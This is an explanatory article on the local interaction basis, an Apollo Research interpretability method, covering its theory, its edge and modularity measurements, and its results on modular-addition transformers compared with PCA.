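# The local interaction basis: what it found in toy networks and why it failed on language models

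## What the local interaction basis is and what it was meant to test

The local interaction basis (LIB) is a way of rewriting the internal activity of a trained neural network so that people can follow its computation more easily. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms networks learn. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, introduced it in *The Local Interaction Basis* in May 2024. They tried it on small networks that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) or sort small photographs into ten classes, and then on two language models. On the small networks, LIB did better on some measures than principal component analysis, the standard technique they compared it with, but it brought no substantial improvement on the language models.

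### Neurons and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer has a list of numbers, called its activations, which the network uses to compute the next layer's list. In the simplest case, it multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is one entry in the list.

Many neurons in such a network are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to understand the network by writing down what each neuron responds to. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an example that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier, where neuron 1929 fires strongly on pictures of lipstick and on pictures of wild boars. The network has to combine this neuron with others to tell the two apart, so a neuron-by-neuron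 description splits a single fact across many entries.

One way round this is to describe the layer's activations in a different basis. The activations of a layer with d neurons form a point in a d-dimensional space, called activation space, with one axis per neuron. A basis is a set of d directions such that every point is a unique weighted sum of them. The neuron axes are one basis among infinitely many, and moving to another changes the coordinates without losing information. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two properties of the input, A and B, with one neuron's activation equal to A + B and the other's equal to A − B. Both neurons are polysemantic, but half their sum is A and half their difference is B, so in a basis with these two quantities as coordinates, each coordinate has one meaning.

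Researchers call a property that a network represents in this way a feature. In the LIB results, the word refers more narrowly to one direction of the chosen basis, whether or not anyone can tell what that direction represents.

It is less clear now than it seemed in 2024 how poor neurons are as units of analysis. ReLU and similar activation functions act on each neuron separately, which favours features that line up with the neuron axes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a circuit of roughly a hundred neurons is enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is motivated by Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalisation across related patterns.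 This work weakens the case for abandoning neurons altogether, but it doesn't justify a return to labelling them one by one, because a small set of neurons can control a behaviour without each having a single meaning.

### Superposition, and the bet against it

If features are directions, the number of features in a layer matters a lot. The network with A and B had two features and two neurons, and its neurons were polysemantic only because the feature directions were at an angle to the neuron axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that such a rotation makes neurons polysemantic even when the features are at right angles to one another.

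The rival explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) links superposition to polysemantic neurons with a pigeonhole argument, that features cannot each have their own neuron if there are more features than neurons. A set of more directions than dimensions is overcomplete, and its directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Three directions spread evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so reading off the strength of one also picks up minus half the strength of each of the others.

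Such interference does little harm when few features are active at once. In the extreme case, a single number can hold two features, one pushing it above zero and the other below. A ReLU recovers either one if the two rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues note that a purely linear readout instead leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Polysemantic neurons fit both explanations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against inferring superposition from them alone. Bushnaq and colleagues chose to test the explanation without superposition, in which a layer's features fit an ordinary, non-overcomplete basis that does not line up with the neurons. They knew of the evidence for superposition, much of which came from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions drawn from a long list. They objected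 to superposition because it was more complex. Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), a short summary of the work, adds that the group wanted to begin with the simplest version of the theory and to make a bet "decorrelated with other research in the field".

According to a footnote in the paper, some parts of activation space may hold features in superposition while others don't. LIB does not handle this case. It can return at most as many features as a layer has dimensions, so if a layer with 768 dimensions carried 5,000 features, no choice of basis would separate them all. This limit lets LIB search for features with linear algebra alone, without training an auxiliary network or guessing the number of features.

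### Parameters that do nothing

To choose which ordinary basis to use, the group turned to degeneracy, the freedom to change a network's parameters without changing what it computes. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the companion paper that supplies the theory, argue that this freedom hides a network's structure. Suppose two neurons carry the same value on every input. The next layer depends only on the sum of the weights it applies to them, so weights of 5 and 1 have the same effect as 3 and 3, or 6 and 0. The separate sizes of the 5 and the 1 are accidents of training, and choosing 6 and 0 shows that one connection is enough. A description free of such accidents should be simpler, and its parts should interact more sparsely. The authors expected to find much of this degeneracy, because singular learning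 theory, a mathematical account of learning in models with redundant parameters, predicts that training favours highly degenerate solutions.

The theory paper identifies three sources of degeneracy: linearly dependent activations within a layer, as in the case of the two neurons; linearly dependent gradients; and ReLU neurons that switch on and off together on the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues show that, for simple feedforward networks, if the degeneracy comes from dependent activations or synchronised ReLUs, there is a representation with at least one missing interaction for every free parameter. This result doesn't carry over to LIB. LIB removes dependent activations and gradients but doesn't account for synchronised ReLUs, and it finds its basis by a different procedure because Bushnaq and colleagues considered the one in their proof too cumbersome to use in practice.

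### The transformation

LIB begins with principal component analysis (PCA). The researcher runs the network over a dataset, records the activations $f$ of one layer and subtracts each neuron's average. The matrix $H$ performs this subtraction using a constant entry of 1 that LIB adds to every layer, which also absorbs the network's bias terms. PCA then finds the direction along which the centred activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The matrix $U$ rotates the activations onto these principal components, and the diagonal matrix $D$ lists their variances.

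LIB then drops components with near-zero variance, since they take practically the same value on every input. The default cutoff in the code is $10^{-15}$, so only components that are almost exactly constant are dropped at this step. LIB divides each remaining component by its standard deviation, which gives them all a variance of 1 and is called whitening. This is multiplication by $(D^{1/2})^{+}$, where $D^{1/2}$ is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations and the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which here replaces each nonzero diagonal entry with its reciprocal and leaves the zeros alone.

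LIB whitens the activations to remove PCA's ranking of the directions by variance. Once every direction has variance 1 and none correlates with another, any further rotation preserves both properties, so LIB can use gradients to choose the rotation.

For a single input, the Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the current layer's directions. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which feature i in the next layer changes as the activation moves along direction j in the current layer. LIB stacks the Jacobians for every input in the dataset into one tall matrix, with a row for each combination of an input and a next-layer feature. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions in the current layer, the right singular vectors, and singular values that measure how strongly the next layer responds to each direction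 over the whole dataset. This is like a PCA of the gradients without the centring. In practice, the implementation averages the products $J^{\top}J$ over the inputs and factors the result as $V^{\top}\Lambda V$, where $V$ is the rotation onto the singular vectors and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the squared singular values divided by the number of inputs.

Directions with near-zero singular values drop out, because the next layer doesn't respond to them. LIB multiplies each of the others by its singular value, the corresponding entry of $\Lambda^{1/2}$, so that directions with more influence come out larger. The whole transformation of a layer is $\hat f = C f$, with

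$$C = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, (D^{1/2})^{+}\, U\, H.$$

Applied from right to left, the factors centre the activations, rotate them, whiten them, rotate them again and rescale them. Two lines in the paper's appendix print $V$ and $\Lambda^{1/2}$ in the opposite order, but the general formula and the pseudocode both put the rescaling last, which is necessary for each singular value to multiply its own direction.

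The Jacobians for each layer use the next layer's LIB features, so LIB computes the bases backwards from the last layer to the first. At the last layer, it only centres the activations and rotates them to their principal components, without rescaling. The backward order is also useful because once LIB has dropped a direction from the next layer because nothing later depends on it, influence on that direction no longer counts in the present layer.

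The basis is called "local" because it uses gradients to the adjacent layer. The theory paper proposed an interaction basis that used gradients all the way to the final layer. Bushnaq and colleagues tried both, got similar results and kept the local version because it takes less compute.

LIB needs some adaptation for transformers, the architecture of current language models. Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a separate list of activations at each position, and what happens at one position can depend on earlier ones. LIB uses one basis for all positions, so the sum over Jacobians has to run over all pairs of positions as well as over inputs. To reduce the computation, the method approximates this sum by giving the outputs at different positions random plus or minus signs, adding them up and differentiating the result. The paper reports that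 one random draw per input was enough, since the error was typically small next to the error from the limited dataset size. The method also joins the activations of parallel components into one long vector, because each layer in the analysis must contain everything that later layers depend on.

### Two small examples

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated directions, a and b, and its activations have a variance of 100 along a and 1 along b. The next layer has a single feature equal to 2b, so it doesn't depend on a, and its gradient with respect to b is 2. PCA ranks a first because a has 99% of the layer's variance. LIB starts from the same two directions but whitens them, dividing a by 10 and leaving b unchanged, so both have variance 1. The Jacobian with respect to the whitened directions is (0, 2) on every input. Direction a therefore has a singular value of 0, so LIB drops it and keeps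 b, rescaled to 2b.

LIB measures the importance of a direction by its standard deviation multiplied by its gradient, so a change of units doesn't affect it. Suppose we store 20b instead of b in the layer and divide the outgoing weight by 20 to compensate. The network computes exactly what it did before, but PCA's ranking flips because the variance along b is now 400. In LIB, the gradient falls to 0.1 and whitening divides the activation by 20, so the singular value is still 2. Bushnaq and colleagues prove a general version of this for the earlier interaction basis. Any invertible linear change to a layer's activations leaves the basis the same, apart from reversed signs, if the weights undo the change and no two of the relevant eigenvalues are equal.

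The other example concerns interactions. Let a linear layer multiply one input by 3 and another by 2, so that its matrix is diag(3, 2). Each output depends on one input, and the layer has two connections. Rotate the input and output axes by 45 degrees and the same layer becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now there are four connections, although the function is the same. PCA may well pick the wrong axes here. If the inputs spread equally in all directions, all rotations of the input axes are equally good principal components. The singular vectors of the Jacobian single out the original axes. After LIB's rescaling, the input features are three times the first input and twice the second, and each passes unchanged to one feature of the next layer.

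The theory paper proves that in any network made only of linear layers, each LIB feature feeds exactly one feature of the next layer. Real networks are nonlinear, and their Jacobians change from input to input. Suppose that the inputs are already white and that the Jacobian is diag(3, 2) for half of them and the 45-degree version for the rest. No single pair of bases gives two connections on every input. LIB would give axes halfway between the two sets, 22.5 degrees from each, and the interactions would be sparse for neither half. Bushnaq and colleagues say in a footnote that decomposing the stacked matrix is a guess at the best basis for a whole dataset, and that they have not proven it gives the sparsest interactions in all cases. How much this matters depends on how far the Jacobians of a trained network vary, which we can't determine from theory alone.

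### The predictions

The experiments compared LIB only with PCA. Because PCA is also the first half of LIB, the comparison isolates what the gradients add. The authors expected LIB to improve on PCA in several respects, but they had much stronger reasons to expect some of these improvements than others.

The safest prediction was computational relevance, meaning that LIB should leave out directions that vary a good deal but affect nothing later in the network, as it left out direction a. LIB's construction nearly guarantees this, but experiments were needed to find out whether trained networks contain enough such directions for their removal to matter.

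It was less certain that the features would interact sparsely. The linear theorem supports this prediction, but the variation of Jacobians across inputs is a reason to doubt it. If the features are nodes in a graph and the influences between adjacent layers are edges, the LIB graph should need fewer edges than the PCA graph to keep the network performing well. The experiments tested this by deleting edges, weakest first.

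The graph should also separate into modules, groups of nodes that connect more to each other than to the rest. The argument again came from degeneracy. When two parts of a network don't interact, changing the free parameters in one part cannot reduce the freedom in the other. The network as a whole therefore has more freedom, and training should favour such networks. Bushnaq and colleagues make this argument only with all else equal, and concede that non-modular solutions might be so much more numerous that training usually ends in one of them.

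Last, the directions should be interpretable, meaning that a person who looks at what activates a direction should be able to tell what it tracks. The theory paper only conjectures that they will be. Nothing in the formula for $C$ refers to meaning, and a direction can vary, influence the next layer and have few connections without corresponding to anything a person would recognise.

These hopes rest on two assumptions, which the authors state. The first is that features fit a non-overcomplete basis, and the second is that linear dependencies among activations and among gradients are the main sources of freedom in the parameters. Good results on all four counts would have supported the two assumptions together, but a failure could have meant that either one, or the guess about stacked Jacobians, was wrong.

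## How relevance, sparsity and modules were measured

To test these predictions, the researchers built an interaction graph for each network. Each feature has an edge to every feature in the next layer, and each edge has a number for how strongly the earlier feature influences the later one. They used these numbers to look for features without influence, decide which connections to delete first and search for modules, so most of the results depend on how well the numbers measure influence.

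### The strength of an edge

In a linear layer, the influence of one feature on another is the feature's value times the weight that connects them. In a nonlinear layer, the effective weight changes from input to input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, a method that began in economics as a way to divide a shared cost. On an input $x$, the attribution of feature $i$ in the next layer to feature $j$ in the current one is

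$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F_i(z)}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z=\alpha f(x)} d\alpha .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of the current layer's feature values, and $F$ is the function that computes the next layer's features from them. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activations move in a straight line from zero to their actual values. The formula averages the gradient along this line and multiplies the average by the feature's value.

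For example, a layer might have two features, a and b, and outputs u = ReLU(a − b) and v = ReLU(b − a). If a is 2 and b is 3, then u is 0 and v is 1. Along the straight line from zero to this input, v has a gradient of 1 with respect to b and −1 with respect to a, so its attributions are 3 to b and −2 to a. These add up to 1, the value of v. The output u stays at 0 along this line, so both of its attributions are 0. Attributions add up to the output whenever zero input gives zero output, which is one reason the researchers folded the bias terms into the weights.

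Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post defending the method, derives it from five requirements. One is completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the output. Another is that a feature gets zero attribution if the output doesn't depend on it. The first four requirements don't determine which path to take from zero to the actual activations, and the path can affect the attributions. For example, if the output is the product of a and b and both equal 1, switching on a first and b second attributes everything to b, while increasing them together attributes half to each. The fifth requirement is that in a basis with one axis along the activation vector, that axis gets the whole attribution. The post sketches a proof that only the straight path satisfies this requirement.

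Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found problems with earlier claims that integrated gradients are unique and fixed them by adding an axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove uniqueness from four different sets of axioms. But the proofs only matter to someone who accepts the axioms, and one commenter on the post rejected completeness and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the starting point. The starting point also has to be chosen, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains for all methods of this type, and Apollo Research admitted it had no principled way to choose one.

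In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluated the gradient only at the endpoint, $\alpha = 1$, instead of computing the integral. This shortcut is exact for ReLU layers, because scaling all the activations by the same positive factor never changes the sign of a neuron's input, so the gradient is constant along the line. The team found it a good approximation for GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU used in the language models, but its accuracy depends on the neuron's input. At an input of 3, GELU outputs 3.00 and the shortcut gives 3.04, but at an input of 1 the output is 0.84 and the shortcut gives 1.08. At −1 the shortcut gets the sign wrong, giving 0.08 instead of −0.16.

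The paper uses the shortcut throughout, but it is harder to justify for attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Attention divides its weight among positions with a function whose gradient is close to zero once one position has nearly all the weight. The endpoint gradient can then miss an influence that the full integral would capture along the path. The paper gives no error figures for the shortcut.

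### From one input to a dataset

The edge in the graph is the root mean square of the attributions over the dataset:

$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D} A_{ij}(x)^2}.$$

A plain average would let positive and negative attributions cancel. LIB centres its features, so each has an average of zero. In a linear layer, the attribution is the weight times the feature, so the average attribution would be zero for every edge, however large the weight. For example, if the weight is 2 and a feature is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, the attributions are +2 and −2, which have an average of 0 and a root mean square of 2.

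The team first tried to attribute a single overall measure of a feature's size on the dataset, but dropped this after finding counterexamples, including cases of cancellation. In the code's documentation, *rib (LIB)*, the developers describe the combination of the Jacobian basis and squared edges as the "most up-to-date and possibly correct version".

In transformers, some attributions still cancel because the formula sums them over all earlier positions before squaring. If a feature raises a value in the next layer from one position and lowers it equally from another, it contributes nothing to the edge on that input.

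Squaring also gives little weight to rare interactions. An attribution of 10 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest gives an edge of 0.1, the same as an attribution of 0.1 on every input. In the discussion under Apollo Research's post, a member of the team replied to a related worry that the cutoff for relevant edges has to be low enough to keep connections that matter on only a handful of inputs. But the experiments set the cutoff by average performance, which barely changes if the network fails on a handful of inputs.

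### Removing an edge

An edge is a statistic, so deleting it from the graph doesn't by itself change the network. To test whether the network needs the edge from b to u in the small layer above, the researcher runs the layer twice on the same input:

1. In the first pass, the researcher sets b to 0 and keeps only u, which is now ReLU(2 − 0) = 2.
2. In the second pass, b keeps its value of 3, and the researcher keeps only v, which is still 1.
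3. The researcher splices the two results into the pair (2, 1) and runs the rest of the network on it.

In this way b still influences v but no longer influences u. Removing many edges at once takes a separate pass for each output feature that has a different set of inputs switched off. Removing a whole node takes only one pass, because setting the feature to 0 removes its influence on every output. The features are centred, so setting one to 0 replaces it with its average over the dataset.

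The spliced pair cannot occur in the intact layer, where u and v are never both positive because one takes a − b and the other b − a. The later layers never received such a combination in training, so they may do badly because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the connection matters. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this risk but reply that the technique is common and seems to work in practice. Setting a feature to a fixed value is also not the only option. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose another way of disabling components and report that it measures their importance better than earlier methods.

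The same example shows how edge size can be misleading. On this input, the attribution of u to b was 0, yet removing the edge changed u from 0 to 2. The feature b was keeping u at 0, but the attribution missed this because the gradient of an inactive ReLU is 0. Over a whole dataset, inputs on which u is active will usually give the edge some size, but ranking edges by size may still give a different order from ranking them by how much harm their removal does.

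One measure of relevance was the number of features a network needs to keep its performance, found by removing nodes. For the modular addition networks, Bushnaq and colleagues also counted features with incoming edges but no outgoing ones, which the network computes but does not use. They counted by eye from the drawn graphs, called the measure rough and expected some false positives.

### The fewest edges that suffice

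To measure sparsity, the researchers ranked all edges between two adjacent layers by size and removed as many as they could, smallest first, while keeping performance above a threshold. They found the stopping point by bisection. If performance stays above the threshold without the smallest half of the edges, the next trial removes three quarters of them, and otherwise one quarter, and so on. Two layers of 60 features have 3,600 edges between them, so bisection needs about 12 trials, consistent with the 10 to 20 the researchers report.

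Bisection works properly only if removing more edges never improves the loss, but in the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues mention that deleting parts of a modular addition transformer can improve it. Ranking edges by size can also cause errors, because an important edge with a small value is removed early and stops the search too soon. The count is therefore an upper bound on the number of edges the network needs, and a different, smaller selection might be enough.

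The thresholds differ between the networks.

| Network | Performance to maintain |
|---|---|
| Modular addition transformers | Accuracy above 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | Accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original |
| GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M | Cross-entropy loss at most 0.1 above the original |

The first two thresholds are strict. The modular addition networks start at 100% accuracy and may get at most eight of the roughly 8,900 test sums wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues report that other thresholds gave similar results on this task.

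The threshold for the language models is much looser and allows cross-entropy loss to rise by 0.1. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of this probability falls by about 10%. The paper calls this rise in loss relatively large and the threshold arbitrary, and uses the threshold only to compare LIB with PCA on the same model. So a language model that can lose 90% of its edges under this rule isn't necessarily as sparse as a classifier that can lose 90% under the stricter one.

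### Finding modules

In the theory paper, modularity depends on the number of nodes through which one module influences another. Each such node constrains the first module, whose parameters can no longer change freely in ways that would alter the node's value. Bushnaq and colleagues would have preferred to count the nodes that must be removed to disconnect two modules, but this takes too much computation. They used a score based on edges instead and described the analysis as a first proof of concept.

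Before scoring a graph, they replaced each edge with $\mathcal{E}_{ij} = \log(E_{ij}/\epsilon)$, where the cutoff $\epsilon$ is the smallest edge that the network needs to stay accurate, according to the removal test. An edge 100 times the cutoff counts as much as two edges 10 times the cutoff. This scaling comes from the theory paper, in which Bushnaq and colleagues estimate that the freedom a connection takes away grows with the logarithm of its strength. The estimate assumes that the constraints are independent of one another, which they say is probably rarely quite true. In the theory, connections below the cutoff count as no connection, but the formula as printed would give them negative weights.

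The score, called modularity, compares the weight of the edges inside modules with the weight to expect by chance:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{l,i,j}\left(\mathcal{E}_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j).$$

The sum runs over pairs of nodes in adjacent layers. Here $k$ is the total weight of a node's edges, $m$ is the total weight of all edges, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two nodes are in the same module and 0 otherwise. The resolution parameter $\gamma$ sets how heavily the expected weight counts. Bushnaq and colleagues leave $\gamma$ out of the formula, which is the same as using the default of 1.

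Suppose two features each connect to a counterpart in the next layer with weight 5 and to the other's counterpart with weight 1. Every node then has a total weight of 6, $m$ is 12, and the expected weight for each pair is 36/24 = 1.5. With $\gamma$ at 1, making each feature and its counterpart a module gives a sum of 2 × (5 − 1.5) = 7, while a single module of all four nodes gives 12 − 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the two-module split scores higher. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the same graph gives 8.5 for two modules and 9 for one, so the single module scores higher. This matters because $\gamma$ was tuned to 0.5 for the modular addition graph, the paper's main example.

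No known method finds the best grouping quickly for every large graph, so the researchers used an approximate search called the Leiden algorithm (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, *From Louvain to Leiden*, 2018). The algorithm starts with each node in its own module and moves nodes wherever this raises the score. It then checks whether the resulting modules should split, merges each into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. Traag and colleagues prove that the modules it returns are connected. The older Louvain algorithm can return disconnected modules, which made up as much as 16% of its output in their tests.

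Even a good search is limited by the weaknesses of the modularity score. Sparse random graphs with no built-in structure can reach high modularity, as *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs* (2023) explains, so a high score alone is poor evidence of modules. Bushnaq and colleagues don't compare their graphs with randomly rewired ones. Maximizing the score can also merge small modules into larger ones. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, found that a module is most likely to contain smaller ones if it has about $\sqrt{2L}$ or fewer internal links, where $L$ is the number of links in the whole graph. For a graph with 200 links, that is 20. Very different groupings can also score almost equally well, so *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) advises against fully trusting the exact module boundaries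 in any one grouping. The modules are most convincing where researchers already know what the parts of the network should be, as they do for modular addition.

### What a lower edge count would mean

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB only with PCA, which they call a minimal baseline. They did not count edges between neurons or between the features of sparse autoencoders, although they say in a footnote that autoencoder features seemed to them easier to interpret than LIB's. Beating PCA alone wouldn't show that LIB is the best available description of the network. The comparison also depends on how edges are ranked. If an edge's size predicts the harm from removing it better in one basis than in the other, that basis will seem sparser even when both need the same number of edges.

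A sparse graph can also be meaningless. If a linear layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has random weights, LIB still connects each feature to exactly one feature of the next layer, by the theorem for linear networks. The graph needs at most 100 of the 10,000 possible edges, even though the layer computes nothing that anyone could interpret. The group therefore had to judge interpretability separately, by matching features to the known algorithm in modular addition, to the image classes in CIFAR-10, and to the passages of text that activate them in the language models.

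## Modular addition: a test on a network whose algorithm is known

Bushnaq and colleagues tested LIB on modular addition, where they could compare its output with an algorithm that other researchers had already worked out. The networks receive two whole numbers x and y between 0 and 112, followed by an equals sign, and must give the remainder of x + y after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. A network produces a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and its prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

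LIB recovered much of the algorithm, but so did PCA, and on most measures the difference between them was small or varied from network to network.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm by reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer. Later papers call it the clock algorithm because it turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number x becomes the angle 2πkx/113. Adding 113 to x adds k full turns, so numbers with the same remainder when divided by 113 get the same angle.

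The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, a table that gives each input number its initial activations, supplies the cosine and sine of the angles for x and y at a handful of frequencies.
2. Attention and the MLP (the block of neurons that comes after attention) combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
3. For each candidate answer a, the unembedding, the matrix that produces the logits, turns the hand back by the angle for a. The result is cos(2πk(x + y − a)/113). Once step 2 has supplied the cosine and sine of the sum, this is only a weighted sum of the two, so a matrix can compute it.
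4. The unembedding adds up the results for the different frequencies.

The logit for answer a is therefore

$$L(a) = \sum_k c_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(x+y-a)}{113}\right),$$

with a positive weight $c_k$ for each frequency. A cosine never exceeds 1, and this one reaches 1 only if k(x + y − a) is a multiple of 113. Because 113 is prime and k lies between 1 and 56, x + y − a must itself be a multiple of 113, and only the correct answer satisfies this. Every wave in the sum peaks there.

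A single frequency would be enough to give the correct answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. At frequency 38, an answer that is wrong by 3 turns the hand by 3 × 38 = 114 steps of 1/113 of a turn, one step more than a full turn, and scores 0.9985 against 1 for the correct answer. Every other frequency also has a wrong answer that scores almost as high, but at a different distance from the correct answer. At frequency 49, the answer that is wrong by 3 scores −0.31. If a network adds the scores from frequencies 49, 38 and 36 with equal weights, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 2.48, so the gap grows from 0.0015 to 0.52.

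McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this. If a network picks its frequencies at random, the number it needs for a comfortably large gap grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (here 113). The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew in about the same way.

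Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The map from MLP neurons to logits was very close to a matrix of rank 10, with one cosine and one sine direction for each frequency. A good basis for such a network should therefore contain about two directions per frequency, and directions for different frequencies should hardly interact.

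The MLP neurons were already quite orderly. For 433 of the 512, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Bushnaq and colleagues took activations after the embedding, after attention and just before the unembedding, so their graphs don't include the MLP neurons, and they didn't test whether LIB improves on the neuron basis.

### What later work changed

Since the LIB paper came out, other researchers have revised the second step of the algorithm. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had already described an alternative called the pizza, in which attention only adds the points for x and y on the circle. The sum has the coordinates cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B, where A and B are the two angles. By a standard identity,

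$$\cos A + \cos B = 2\cos\left(\frac{A-B}{2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{A+B}{2}\right),$$

so the result depends on the difference between the angles as well as on their sum. Pairs with the same answer land at different distances from the centre and fill a disc instead of lying on a circle. The MLP then has to recover the answer.

Zhong and colleagues thought that networks with learned attention used the clock and that networks with fixed, uniform attention used the pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that both use the disc. They ran PCA on the inputs to all MLP neurons that shared a frequency, including in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the clock and the pizza. In both, two components explained more than 99% of the variance and formed a disc. They conclude that the clock circuit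 "does not occur naturally in practice". Their proof assumes certain patterns in the phases of the neurons' waves, and they checked for these patterns in hundreds of networks trained on addition modulo 59.

McCracken and colleagues give a more abstract account of what these networks have in common, comparing it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. A neuron of frequency 38 that responds to the answer 50 also responds to 47 and 53, because a step of 3 barely moves the hand at that frequency. A neuron of frequency 49 responds to 50 and to the numbers 30 steps away. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct one.

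*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) uses simpler networks, without attention, to explain why each neuron settles on a single frequency. During training, the frequency that starts with the largest amplitude and the best-aligned phase comes to dominate the neuron. Each neuron's output is noisy, but the phases of neurons with the same frequency spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network sums their outputs.

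Frequency is the unit of computation in all these accounts, so it was still reasonable to look for directions and modules that each belong to one frequency. But a direction after attention may well track cos kx + cos ky, the sum of two waves with the same frequency. This affects how the researchers should have counted single-meaning directions.

### The networks and the Fourier labels

Bushnaq and colleagues copied Nanda and colleagues' architecture, a one-layer transformer with activations of width 128, four attention heads of width 32 and 512 ReLU neurons in the MLP. It has no layer norm, the rescaling step common in language models. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The team used 30% of them both to train the networks and to compute the PCA and LIB bases, and kept the rest for testing.

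They trained five networks from different random starting points, called seeds and numbered 0 to 4, for 60,000 passes through the training data. About a third of the way through, the test loss dropped sharply, long after the networks had fitted the training inputs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. All five networks ended with 100% accuracy on both the training and test inputs.

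To label a direction, the team first computed its value on every possible input, giving a 113-by-113 table. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites this table as a constant plus a sum of waves of the form

$$A\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(k_x x + k_y y + \phi)}{113}\right),$$

where the amplitude A is the size of the wave and the phase $\phi$ shifts it sideways. The activations are real numbers, which ties the complex terms of the transform together in pairs and leaves 6,384 possible waves. In practice, almost all of them have an amplitude close to zero.

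Over the full set of inputs, the waves are uncorrelated, and a wave of amplitude A has variance A²/2. The variance of the direction is therefore the sum of the variances of its waves, and each wave accounts for a percentage of that variance. For example, if a direction equals 3 cos(7x + 7y) + 2 cos(31x + 31y), with the factor 2π/113 inside each cosine omitted, the first wave has a variance of 4.5 and the second a variance of 2. The label would be 69% cos(7x + 7y) and 31% cos(31x + 31y).

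The labels leave out the phase, so two directions can have the same label without being duplicates. For example, one may track the cosine of an angle and the other its sine. Some labels also use product terms where these make the label shorter. The product cos 7x cos 7y equals ½ cos(7x + 7y) + ½ cos(7x − 7y), so it can appear as one term instead of two.

### Directions that nothing reads

PCA can't recognise directions that vary but don't affect anything later in the network. In all five networks, it kept many of these directions in the layer just before the unembedding, and LIB didn't. Bushnaq and colleagues call this result "in some sense trivial". The unembedding is a fixed matrix, so we can tell from its weights which directions it ignores. Running PCA on the logits instead of the preceding activations would solve the problem without gradients.

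The layer between attention and the MLP is a better test because the MLP is nonlinear. A transformer carries its activations forward and adds to them at each step, so they can contain information that the network no longer uses or never used. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the embedding contained a sixth frequency that later parts hardly used.

The team inspected the first 25 directions of this layer in each network and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They report about 14 for PCA and 3 for LIB. Their appendix lists 15 for PCA, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. The table gives the counts from the appendix and the results of the test for single-frequency directions.

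| Seed | Apparently irrelevant, LIB | Apparently irrelevant, PCA | Over 90% one Fourier term, LIB | Over 90% one Fourier term, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 15 | 74 | 68 |
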